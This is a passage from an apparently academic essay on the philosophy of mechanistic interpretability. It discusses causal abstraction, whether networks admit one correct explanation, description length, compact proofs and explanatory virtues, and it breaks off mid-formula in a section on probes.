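Causal abstraction resembles Nagel's account of reduction. The alignment corresponds to his bridge principles. In the equality network, "B₁ is 1 if and only if h₁ = h₂" links the two vocabularies, at least for values the network can reach. Statements like this, together with the weights, let one derive everything the circuit implies about C. The derivation covers interventions as well as ordinary runs, so it avoids the barometer problem.

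Like Kim's functional reduction, causal abstraction allows for multiple realisation, because another network could implement the same circuit with different neurons and a different alignment.

In practice, though, researchers often establish the match by experiment instead of deriving it. A few lines of algebra show why the interventions must agree for the equality network. For a language model, high interchange-intervention accuracy is experimental evidence that some part of the network plays the role of B₁, but it does not show how the weights make that part play the role, and showing this is the last step in Kim's model.

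*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stronger relation that would close part of this gap. The usual definitions compare the results of whole interventions. The stronger relation also requires each high-level rule to have its own arrangement of low-level components that computes the same thing once the values are translated. The equality network appears to meet this condition on the values it can reach. The rule for B₁ corresponds to the weights from x₁ and x₂ to h₁ and h₂, and the rule for C to everything after the first hidden layer. The paper leaves open how often typical examples of abstraction would meet the condition.

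Causal abstraction is best understood as a form of reduction that applies to one network at a time. When a high-level account matches the network, facts about the network's parts make the account true, and the alignment shows how. Causal abstraction is an alternative only to explanatory reductionism, because it supports the circuit as the explanation rather than the list of weights.

This holds only if the alignment is reasonably simple. Nagel's derivations would also be worthless if the bridge principles could contain the theory they were supposed to help derive. In the circuit with the idle variable, the statement that links B₂ to D₁ and D₂ is an equality check, so the translation supplies part of the algorithm that appears to be in the circuit.

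## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Even when researchers allow only simple translations, more than one algorithm may match the same network. Whether this is a problem depends on what makes an explanation correct. On the ontic view, an explanation is correct if it matches structure that exists in the network. On the epistemic view, it is correct if it helps someone understand the network, and it may include idealisations that aid understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the ontic requirement with a pen that falls off a desk. Saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen, describes a chain of causes but is not an ontic explanation, because there is no aether.

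On the epistemic view, nobody should expect a single correct explanation, because people differ in what they know and what they need. For example, an engineer who wants to steer a model can work with a rougher account than an auditor who has to guarantee its behaviour. The ontic view makes a single correct explanation seem more likely but not certain, since a network could contain several structures worth describing.

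Ayonrinde and Jaburi want mechanistic interpretability to produce ontic explanations, but they accept that the best explanation depends partly on the interpreter's concepts and goals. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. They claim that all interpreters still have the same target, though they may describe it in more or less detail.

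### One explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this target the ur-explanation, from the German prefix for "original". It is the idealised explanation of a network's behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the network's learned representations and the computations it performs on them. They suggest that the account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues comes close to one.

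They argue for ur-explanations by adapting Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Their version goes approximately like this:

1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions about new data.
2. This would be a miracle if their internal structures did not correspond, at least roughly, to structures in the world.
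3. Therefore these networks contain approximately true theories of their tasks, which are their ur-explanations.
4. Suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations respond to interventions as representations should. It would be another miracle if the explanation were nothing like the ur-explanation.
5. Therefore such an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

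Ayonrinde and Jaburi then add, in a single sentence, that ur-explanations are unique. Their argument does not support this, because a theory's success makes it unlikely that the theory is completely wrong but does not show that no other theory would succeed equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) discusses a standard example from physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same experimental predictions.

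A network may have more than one correct explanation even though it is deterministic. For any input, there is one complete record of the computation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi say amounts to a proof that the network gives the output it does. But they also say that such a record is rarely a good explanation. To produce a better one, researchers have to summarise the record, and several summaries may fit it.

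### The same answers by different steps

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the steps to match. Suppose that for an input x, the explanation predicts the activations s_i(x) at layer i, and the network's actual activations are h_i(x). The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs D to the extent that

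s_i(x) ≈ h_i(x) for every layer i and every x in D

A task from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* shows how an explanation can have one of the two kinds of faithfulness without the other. A program receives a list of n whole numbers, each between 1 and n, and checks whether the list contains every number from 1 to n exactly once. For n = 3, the answer is "yes" for 3, 1, 2 and "no" for 2, 1, 2. One program sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3. Another looks for duplicates, which is enough because three numbers from 1 to 3 with no duplicates must include all three.

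| | Sorting program | Counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2 |
| Intermediate result | 1, 2, 2 | one 1, two 2s, no 3s |
| Check | Is this 1, 2, 3? | Does any number appear twice? |
| Answer | No | No |

Each program is a behaviourally faithful account of the other, but not an explanatorily faithful one. The difference would matter if an input included a number outside the permitted range. Given 1, 2, 4, the sorting program would output "no", but a program that only looked for duplicates would output "yes".

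The definition of explanatory faithfulness has some gaps. An exact copy of the network satisfies it, just as it satisfies Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement. An account in terms of sorted lists predicts no activations until someone supplies an alignment map, which again raises the problem of overly flexible translations. The definition also covers only the activations that inputs in D produce, so two accounts can predict all of these equally well but make different predictions about what would happen if a researcher changed one.

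### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues used exhaustive search to test whether a network's explanation is unique. They trained networks so small that a computer could check a very large share of the possible explanations. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

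They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and then interpreted the neurons in those parts. A circuit passed if it had no errors:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the network agree) = 0

An interpretation assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as AND, and a threshold for turning its activation into 0 or 1. It passed if it was consistent, meaning that each neuron's value always matched what its gate would compute from the values of the neurons before it.

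The algorithm-first search started with a logical formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. A mapping from neurons to steps passed if its interchange-intervention accuracy was 100%.

| Search | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total |
| Algorithm first | 159 mappings for the two formulas tested, including some for each formula |

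Méloux and colleagues list the 24 interpretations of one circuit, from another XOR network of the same size, and these show where some of the variety comes from. Call two of its neurons N₁ and N₂. To judge by the thresholds listed, both have their highest activation when the two inputs are 0, a middle one when one input is 1, and their lowest when both are. With a low threshold, such a neuron computes "not both". With a high threshold, it computes "neither". A later neuron, N₃, combines the two, and the output reverses N₃. Two of the 24 interpretations are:

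| | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | not both | neither | if N₁, then N₂ | not N₃ |
| Reading B | neither | not both | if N₂, then N₁ | not N₃ |

In both readings, N₃ is 0 only when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, which means exactly one input is 1. The readings use the same formula but swap the roles of N₁ and N₂. Méloux and colleagues count this as a conflict. They call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

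Some of these conflicts arise because every neuron had to have just two values. With three values, one could say that N₁ and N₂ each track how many inputs are 1, and readings A and B would be two simplifications of that statement. But this would not account for the 85 circuits.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search skipped the larger circuits.

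Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that such simple tasks exaggerate the problem. Apart from noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But the problem remained with realistic data. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 passing circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

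### Overlapping causes in language models

Nobody can check every explanation of a language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, checked every subset of some small groups of neurons. Yavuz asked the models questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model was asked only for the middle step, here France. This made the model prefer "France" to "Paris".

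Across three small models, such changes reversed the preference in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference alone. This was more common when the model's initial confidence in its answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was higher (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

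These results are evidence against calling any one set of neurons "the" cause of an answer, but weaker evidence of rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so a single explanation could be that many neurons each push the answer a little, and enough of them together change it. If so, different subsets should be able to change the answer, and fewer subsets should be able to when the model is confident.

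### Feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders present a similar problem, because the number of features they find depends on choices the researcher makes. A larger autoencoder can divide one feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, separate directions for cities and rivers might replace a single direction for place names.

The penalty on coefficients can favor separate directions for related concepts over a shared one. Suppose that the activation for any place name is 4 units along a shared direction g, plus 3 units at right angles to g, pointing one way for cities and the opposite way for rivers. An autoencoder with room for only one direction might use g, which leaves some error. A larger one could represent a city exactly in two ways. It could combine g with a direction for the difference, using coefficients of 4 and 3, which add up to 7. Or it could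 use a single direction pointing straight at the activation for cities, with a coefficient of √(4² + 3²) = 5, which gives a smaller penalty. The resulting dictionary has separate entries for cities and rivers, and nothing in it indicates that they share g.

Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting looks like a defect only to someone who assumes that a network has one true decomposition. They are right that coarse and fine features need not conflict, since every city is also a place. One later component might respond only to the part of the activation that cities and rivers share, while another responds to the difference between them. Researchers can test this by changing one part and leaving the other alone. If no later component responded to the difference, the finer dictionary would still describe the activations accurately, but it would misrepresent what the model uses.

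### Stricter tests

If too many explanations pass, the tests can be made harder. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not single one out. Tests that use interventions seem more promising. In the XOR network that contains N₁ and N₂, the circuit-first search found 114,230 interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues instead tried 56 formulas for XOR and required perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, only four had a mapping that passed. They also suggest that an explanation should account for all the network's states and justify anything it leaves out, which is roughly what the causal abstraction error tests.

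Scoring methods for circuits also differ in strictness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them on language models. The lenient method keeps every outgoing connection of any component that sends a signal in the circuit, while the strict method keeps only the circuit's own connections. The lenient method raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, but many different circuits also did well under the strict method.

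Stricter tests are useful because they eliminate wrong explanations, but there is little reason to expect them to leave exactly one. The triviality theorem also implies that no test of matching interventions can be strict enough if it allows every possible translation.

### Treating some explanations as equivalent

Another possible response is that circuits can differ and still share the connections that account for most of their performance. Makou and colleagues ran an automatic search for circuits that continue a repeated sequence in five Pythia models, using text with rarer or more common tokens. The 75 circuits they found differed from one another, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of token also helped with other kinds. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by the circuits for most kinds of token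 were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one circuit from a class of interchangeable ones. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they ran the tests on six small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations had shown that the two rules used different components, and the tests did find separate mechanisms.

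A network may have one mechanism for a task even if many circuits describe it. To make this precise, researchers need to define when interpretations are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so the paper introduces a score called congruity, which relies on a sample. For each of two networks, researchers make variants by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear translations. If the two networks share an interpretation, each comparison should go either way about half the time.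 Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of trials in which each network is closer to its own variant. Then

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

This is 1 if both shares are one half, and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

The researchers tested the score on networks built to detect whether a list contains each number once. They wrote four versions of the sorting program and two of the counting program, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting versions but 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

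This definition still depends on the level of description. Sorting upwards and sorting downwards are different interpretations at one level but the same at a coarser one. At the coarsest level, where the interpretation is only "takes a list and gives the right answer", every network that does the task implements it. The definition is also somewhat circular, because someone has to identify a circuit before altering the components outside it. If several circuits pass, the components that are safe to alter may differ from one circuit to another.

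Standard methods can also produce circuits for the same task that are not interchangeable. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched a small GPT-2 model for the circuit that handles the giving task, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, which was mostly in early layers in 48% of cases and mostly in late layers in 44%. Even among circuits of the same size, two chosen at random were in different parts of the network 27% of the time, and their functional agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.015.

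The study covers only one model and one task, and many of the circuits may have been poor explanations. Just over half of them came from settings where the quality measure rejected only 13 of 3,960 candidates. The study is therefore better evidence that reasonable analysts can reach contradictory conclusions than that those conclusions are equally good.

### Pluralism and an untried intervention

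Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes. They would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it matches the network's one real structure.

Pluralism is sensible when accounts answer different questions or differ in detail. But Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same goal and the same way of simplifying, so their results are harder to reconcile with pluralism.

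Readings A and B of the XOR circuit, for example, both fit every activation the circuit produces on ordinary inputs. Suppose a researcher runs the circuit on the input 0, 0 but sets N₁ to the middle value it has when exactly one input is 1. In reading A, N₁ means "not both", which is still true at the middle value, so the answer should stay the same. In reading B, N₁ means "neither", so the middle value counts as 0 and the answer should change.

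| | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change, both readings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the change, reading A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the change, reading B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The consistency test did not include this intervention. The circuit will produce only one output, so one of the predictions is wrong. Making the same change to N₂ instead would reverse the predictions. If the circuit produced the same output in both cases, both readings would be wrong.

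A pluralist could still use either reading to describe what the circuit does on ordinary inputs, but she could not accept both as guides to intervention. Williams and colleagues judge explanations partly by how well they guide intervention, so by their standard researchers have a reason to run the experiment.

Yavuz reports an experiment on a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions. The selected neurons might have carried information about the particular question, such as which city was the capital, or they might have supplied a constant signal that the model needed for any question of this kind.

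Both accounts fit the results so far, but they predict different effects from replacing the neurons' activations with those from another question. The replacement should disturb the answer if the neurons carry information about the question, but not if they carry a constant signal. When Yavuz made the replacement, the model's preference barely changed. The neurons' activations were almost the same for every question.

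If two accounts agreed about every possible intervention, no experiment on the network could decide between them, and we would choose one for convenience, as we often do with the two formulations of mechanics. Each precise question about what an intervention on a network would do has one correct answer. This makes some explanations wrong, but it doesn't establish Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that only one is right.

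## How much detail a good explanation keeps

Explanations of a network that pass the same tests can differ greatly in length. The complete list of weights is at one extreme, and it reproduces every output but gives a reader almost no understanding. A summary such as "this model predicts the next word of a text" is at the other. Anyone can follow it, but it leaves out nearly everything the model does, including which words it predicts. Philosophers and researchers have proposed several ways to measure the quality of explanations between these extremes.

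### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019) proposes in *Understanding as Compression* that to understand something is to be able to reconstruct a lot of information about it from a little. A student who has just crammed for a logic exam might be able to recite more facts about logic than the teacher, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps. The teacher has not memorised the proof but can recreate it from some basic facts, rules and rules of thumb. Wilkenfeld also recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof so that he could write it down quickly, but who would have been lost if he had forgotten even one fairly trivial step.

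On this account, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. She needs both the description and the ability to derive details from it. For example, someone who knows the five frequencies and the angle-sum identities can work out roughly how the network that adds modulo 113 scores any answer, without looking at its weights.

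An obvious objection is that a zip program can shrink a file of weights without explaining anything. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give a historical version in *Why We Care About Understanding*. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary records to three laws. Rewriting the records in shorthand would also have shortened them, but it would not have helped astronomers understand the heavens any better.

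Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, in which someone learns a quick rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof and memorises the rest by rote. He agrees that this would not help her understand the proof, but replies that his account is about people. A computer could store a proof as patterns of symbols, but he thinks it would be surprising if a person could, and the kinds of compression that people find useful generally improve understanding. This reply does not resolve the stenographer case, since people do use shorthand. Someone who knew Brahe's records in shorthand would have the same information in a shorter form, which seems to count as better understanding by Wilkenfeld's definition.

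A better reply is that compressed versions differ in what people can do with them. An online post, *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, points out that recovering one piece of information from a zip file requires processing the whole file, whereas a person who understands a subject can answer a specific question without reviewing everything she knows. Unlike the shorthand, Kepler's laws also apply to dates on which Brahe recorded nothing.

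Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding differs from compression. In their view, someone who understands a subject has a mental model of how its parts are connected. She can predict many facts from this model, so she does not need to store them separately. Compression is therefore a by-product of understanding, or its "shadow", and it can also arise in other ways. *Compressing Graphs* makes the related proposal that what a person understands has the form of a compressible graph of connections.

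Queloz and Beckmann also argue that people value short accounts because they need to show others that they understand something and to teach it in conversation. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't need to do either, so it may develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex for people to read. If this is right, an explanation's shortness is only some evidence that it captures how a network's parts depend on one another.

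### Minimum description length

A short explanation is not much use if it is mostly wrong. The principle of minimum description length, which Wilkenfeld borrows from statistics, measures both length and error in bits:

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

D is the data and M is a hypothesis about it. L(M) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | M) is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data exactly from the hypothesis. The best hypothesis minimizes L(M) + L(D | M).

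Suppose a sequence of 1,000 zeros and ones alternates except in ten places. Writing it out takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule that it alternates might take 100 bits, and each exception takes about 10 more, enough to identify one of 1,000 positions, for a total of about 200 bits. For a neural network, the data is the network's behaviour. The list of weights is a very long hypothesis that needs no corrections, and replacing it with the one-line summary would require a huge number of them.

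The principle also discourages overfitting, or treating random noise as part of the pattern. Wilkenfeld's example is a set of 22 points scattered around a quadratic curve. A polynomial of degree ten can pass closer to the points, but it will probably predict new ones less well. He concedes that his account favours the more complicated curve for someone who wants to understand only those 22 points. The best explanation therefore depends on how much it is meant to cover, and the best account of a language model for one set of prompts may not be the best for a wider set.

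Counting bits can give different results from other measures of simplicity. Researchers usually judge how simple a sparse autoencoder's output is by counting the directions active at once, which encourages feature splitting. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed measuring description length instead. It takes about 13 bits to pick one direction out of 8,000 but about 16 to pick one out of 64,000, so by this measure a larger dictionary is better only if it saves bits elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, report that this change avoided unwanted feature splitting, gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and made the explanation unique. But the dictionary with the shortest description may not be the one whose directions matter to the network's later layers.

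Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the principle to whole explanations. They want explanations to be compositional, meaning that each part of the network has its own description, and the descriptions combine to explain the behaviour of the whole. They then split the cost of communicating the network's behaviour into two terms:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

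Gauderis and colleagues assess an explanation by its complexity and its error, where a larger error means a less faithful explanation. Statisticians usually minimise the sum of the two, because they have only noisy data about the system they are studying. Interpretability researchers have the network itself, so Gauderis and colleagues recommend setting a limit on the error and looking for the simplest explanation within it. The limit applies to every part of the network as well as to the final output. Otherwise, researchers could describe each part as "a mathematical function", which would be true but useless.

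The complexity of an explanation also depends on who is reading it. Gauderis and colleagues prove that it is no greater than the sum of two other costs:

L(explanation) ≤ L_rep + L_int

L_rep is the number of bits needed to write down the network's parts and how they are connected. L_int is the effort needed to translate those parts into terms people understand. A zipped weight file would have a small L_rep and a very large L_int.

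The example is a small classifier that uses 64 input features to identify one of two animals and one of two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in a diagram of the network counts as 16.

| How the network is divided | Boxes and wires | Weights | L_rep in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts share a stage | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Colour part is separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

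The last step removes a connection that the colour part did not need, so the network behaves as before. Under the parsimony criterion, a change like this improves the explanation only if it reduces L_rep by at least as much as it increases L_int. Here the separate parts are no harder to understand, so the 80 bits are a net saving.

In a large model, however, compression might replace many simple parts with a few obscure ones, and nobody has a reliable scale for L_int. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always meets the criterion if the method of counting bits ranks networks in order of how difficult humans find them. The proof establishes what a good method would have to do, but not whether any existing method does it, and they acknowledge that the one in their example does not.

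### Scoring an explanation by the proofs it allows

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter measure. It scores an explanation by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it allows and how much accuracy that proof guarantees, so nobody has to judge how readable the explanation is.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. There are only 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so one can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all, without understanding how the network works. But each additional number in the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

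Gross and colleagues found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 20 gets nearly 500 times as much as 15. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and fewer than 2 in 10,000 lists consist entirely of such numbers.

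To turn this explanation into a guarantee, they first proved that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. They then ran the calculation on each network. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The guarantee is tight when b/s is close to 1, where b is the result of the calculation and s is the network's true accuracy. They had to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

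One proof uses the fact that a network of this kind gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. For example, the proof can cover the list 5, 12, 40, 9 by checking lists such as 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9, which contain at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention increases with the size of the number.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
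|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right about its structure. Proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter and left less unexplained, but they guaranteed less.

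The quality of the explanation also affected the guarantee when length stayed about the same. When Gross and colleagues left out a step that uses how little some components vary, the shortest proof in the table guaranteed only 34.9%. Some proofs treated the head's attention as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number. These proofs gave tighter guarantees for networks that fit this description more closely, though even in the clearest case the closeness of fit accounted for only 41% of the variation.

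This measure rightly gives the zip file no advantage, because compressing the weights would not shorten any of these proofs. Someone would still have to unpack the weights and run the network on every input.

However, a weak guarantee does not always mean a poor explanation. The 70.2% is low mainly because Gross and colleagues had to assume that all the small errors in their approximations combined in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 independent errors are each either +0.1 or −0.1. Their sum is typically around 1 in size, but the worst case is 10. In one attempt, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why random errors in a network do not build up, and suggest that future work might estimate the typical case instead. They also say the proofs gave them no qualitatively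 new insights about the networks.

Later researchers have applied compact proofs to other tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that two teams had published conflicting explanations of networks that combine permutations. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wilson Wu and colleagues then showed that a more detailed explanation of such networks gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. The method can therefore give researchers a reason to prefer one explanation to another, at least for small networks.

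The main practical obstacle was that people had to write a new proof for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one list of coefficients. If the reconstruction of one layer is off by at most ε_{l−1}, then the error at the next layer satisfies

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + δ_l

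where K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δ_l is the new error it adds. These bounds grow quickly. If every layer could double an existing error and added 0.1 of its own, the bound after ten layers would be over 100.

For a small language model that writes simple stories, the method gave informative bounds within single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from neurons on which several features act at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders to reduce this overlap. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance for one of these crosscoders, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Reducing the overlap makes the network's computation easier to approximate but does not yet produce a useful guarantee for a complete language model.

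### Explanatory virtues

Proofs and description lengths measure only some of what people want from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a longer list, based on four traditions in the philosophy of science. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. If E is an explanation and x is a set of observations, their main virtues include:

- Accuracy, P(x | E): how probable the explanation makes the observations.
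- Co-explanation, log [P(x | E) / ∏ P(x_i | E)]: how much better it accounts for the observations together than one at a time.
- Fruitfulness: how probable it makes new observations that nobody used in developing it.
- Simplicity: how small its complexity k(E) is, measured by the number of things it refers to, its length in bits, or the shortest program that generates it.
- Being hard to vary: whether log P(x | E) − k(E) is at a local maximum, so that no small change would improve it.
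- Lawfulness: whether it appeals to general laws or principles.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the fifth virtue with an example from the physicist David Deutsch. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. Anyone could replace these characters with others and make the same prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, and it also implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

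Being hard to vary is closely related to minimum description length. Recording an observation that has probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. If k(E) is also measured in bits, the formula for being hard to vary is the negative of the total description length. An explanation is hard to vary when no small edit would reduce that total.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability requires explanations to be falsifiable and trace a causal chain. Among such explanations, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. Their example is the complete record of a network's computation on an input, which is causal, accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable but has none of the three virtues. It doesn't compress the computation or predict anything about other inputs, and it is easy to vary because slightly changing a single weight would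 usually make no difference to the network's performance.

They also assess four methods.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering inputs or activations | Simplifies and can be tested | Gives no causal account |
| Sparse autoencoders | Can be tested on new data, and one dictionary covers many activations | Easy to vary |
| Circuits | Causal and testable | Rarely connected to one another or to general laws |
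| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together | Not yet informative for large models |

One criticism of sparse autoencoders is that they are easy to vary, because researchers could change the coefficients of some directions with hardly any effect on the model's output. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary without a clear justification.

Compact proofs do best in this comparison, but they are a way to evaluate explanations that other methods produce, so they can't replace those methods. Jaburi has also contributed to research on compact proofs. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements on a three-grade scale, and others might grade the methods differently.

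### Where the virtues conflict

The explanatory virtues don't give us a general reason to prefer reductive explanations. Detailed explanations do better on accuracy, but higher-level ones are usually simpler and more lawful. An explanation must trace a causal chain, but it doesn't have to describe the weights, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow the links in the chain to be higher-level entities. The complete record of a computation is as reductive as an explanation can be, and it lacks the virtues they value most.

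The highest level of description does not best satisfy these virtues either. For the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, "it outputs the largest number" is simple and almost always accurate, but it is not causal, so it does not qualify as an explanation of this kind. The account in terms of attention and copying is a causal explanation, and it is much shorter than the list of weights.

Accuracy and simplicity often conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative is both simpler and more accurate. This rules out explanations that are needlessly complex or inaccurate, but it doesn't show which of the rest to choose. An engineer who had to certify one of these networks would prefer the proof that guarantees 95.3%, even though it takes about 16 times as many operations as the one that guarantees 70.2%. Someone who only wanted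 to know how the network finds the largest number would learn little more from the longer proof.

Co-explanation can also conflict with simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite conspiracy theories, which connect many apparently unrelated facts but have to become much more complex to explain away the evidence against them.

Simplicity probably does not always make an explanation of a network more likely to be true. If two accounts fit the same observations, the simpler one may predict new cases better because it is less likely to have fitted noise. But researchers also simplify by leaving out details they know are real, such as the small effect that a number's position has on attention in these networks. This makes the account easier to use but not truer. As with Craver's mechanism sketches, such gaps do little harm if readers know about them. A guarantee like the one in a compact proof also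 bounds how much the missing details could matter.

Completeness and intelligibility conflict less if people can use part of an explanation without reading the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest this property, called local decodability, as a possible further virtue. A full explanation of a language model might be too long for anyone to read, but an engineer could look up why the model refused a particular request. That would work well if the refusal depended on a few parts that researchers could describe separately, but if it depended on thousands of small effects, any answer short enough to read would leave most of them out.

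## What interpretability should aim for

An explanation that suits one purpose may be useless for another. An engineer who wants a model to stop refusing harmless requests needs to know what to change. A regulator deciding whether to approve the model needs to know how it will handle untested requests. A customer whose loan application the model rejected needs a reason she can check and contest. In 2025, people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published competing views of what interpretability should deliver. They disagree partly because they have different purposes in mind.

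### Predicting what a model will do

A description is enough to predict a model's behaviour under familiar conditions. The probe for film and hotel reviews, for example, was useful as long as the mix of reviews stayed the same. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become a convert to probes, which he considers boring but effective.

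Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. According to the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a few directions. Its designs improved on this measure, but nobody could say how much reducing the error mattered if some error remained. The team says it learned far more from trying autoencoders on practical tasks.

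One such task was classification. An ordinary probe's score, w·h + b, can draw on every number in the activation h, while a sparse probe uses only a small set S of an autoencoder's coefficients z, each with its own weight u:

sparse score = (sum of u_i z_i over the i in S) + b

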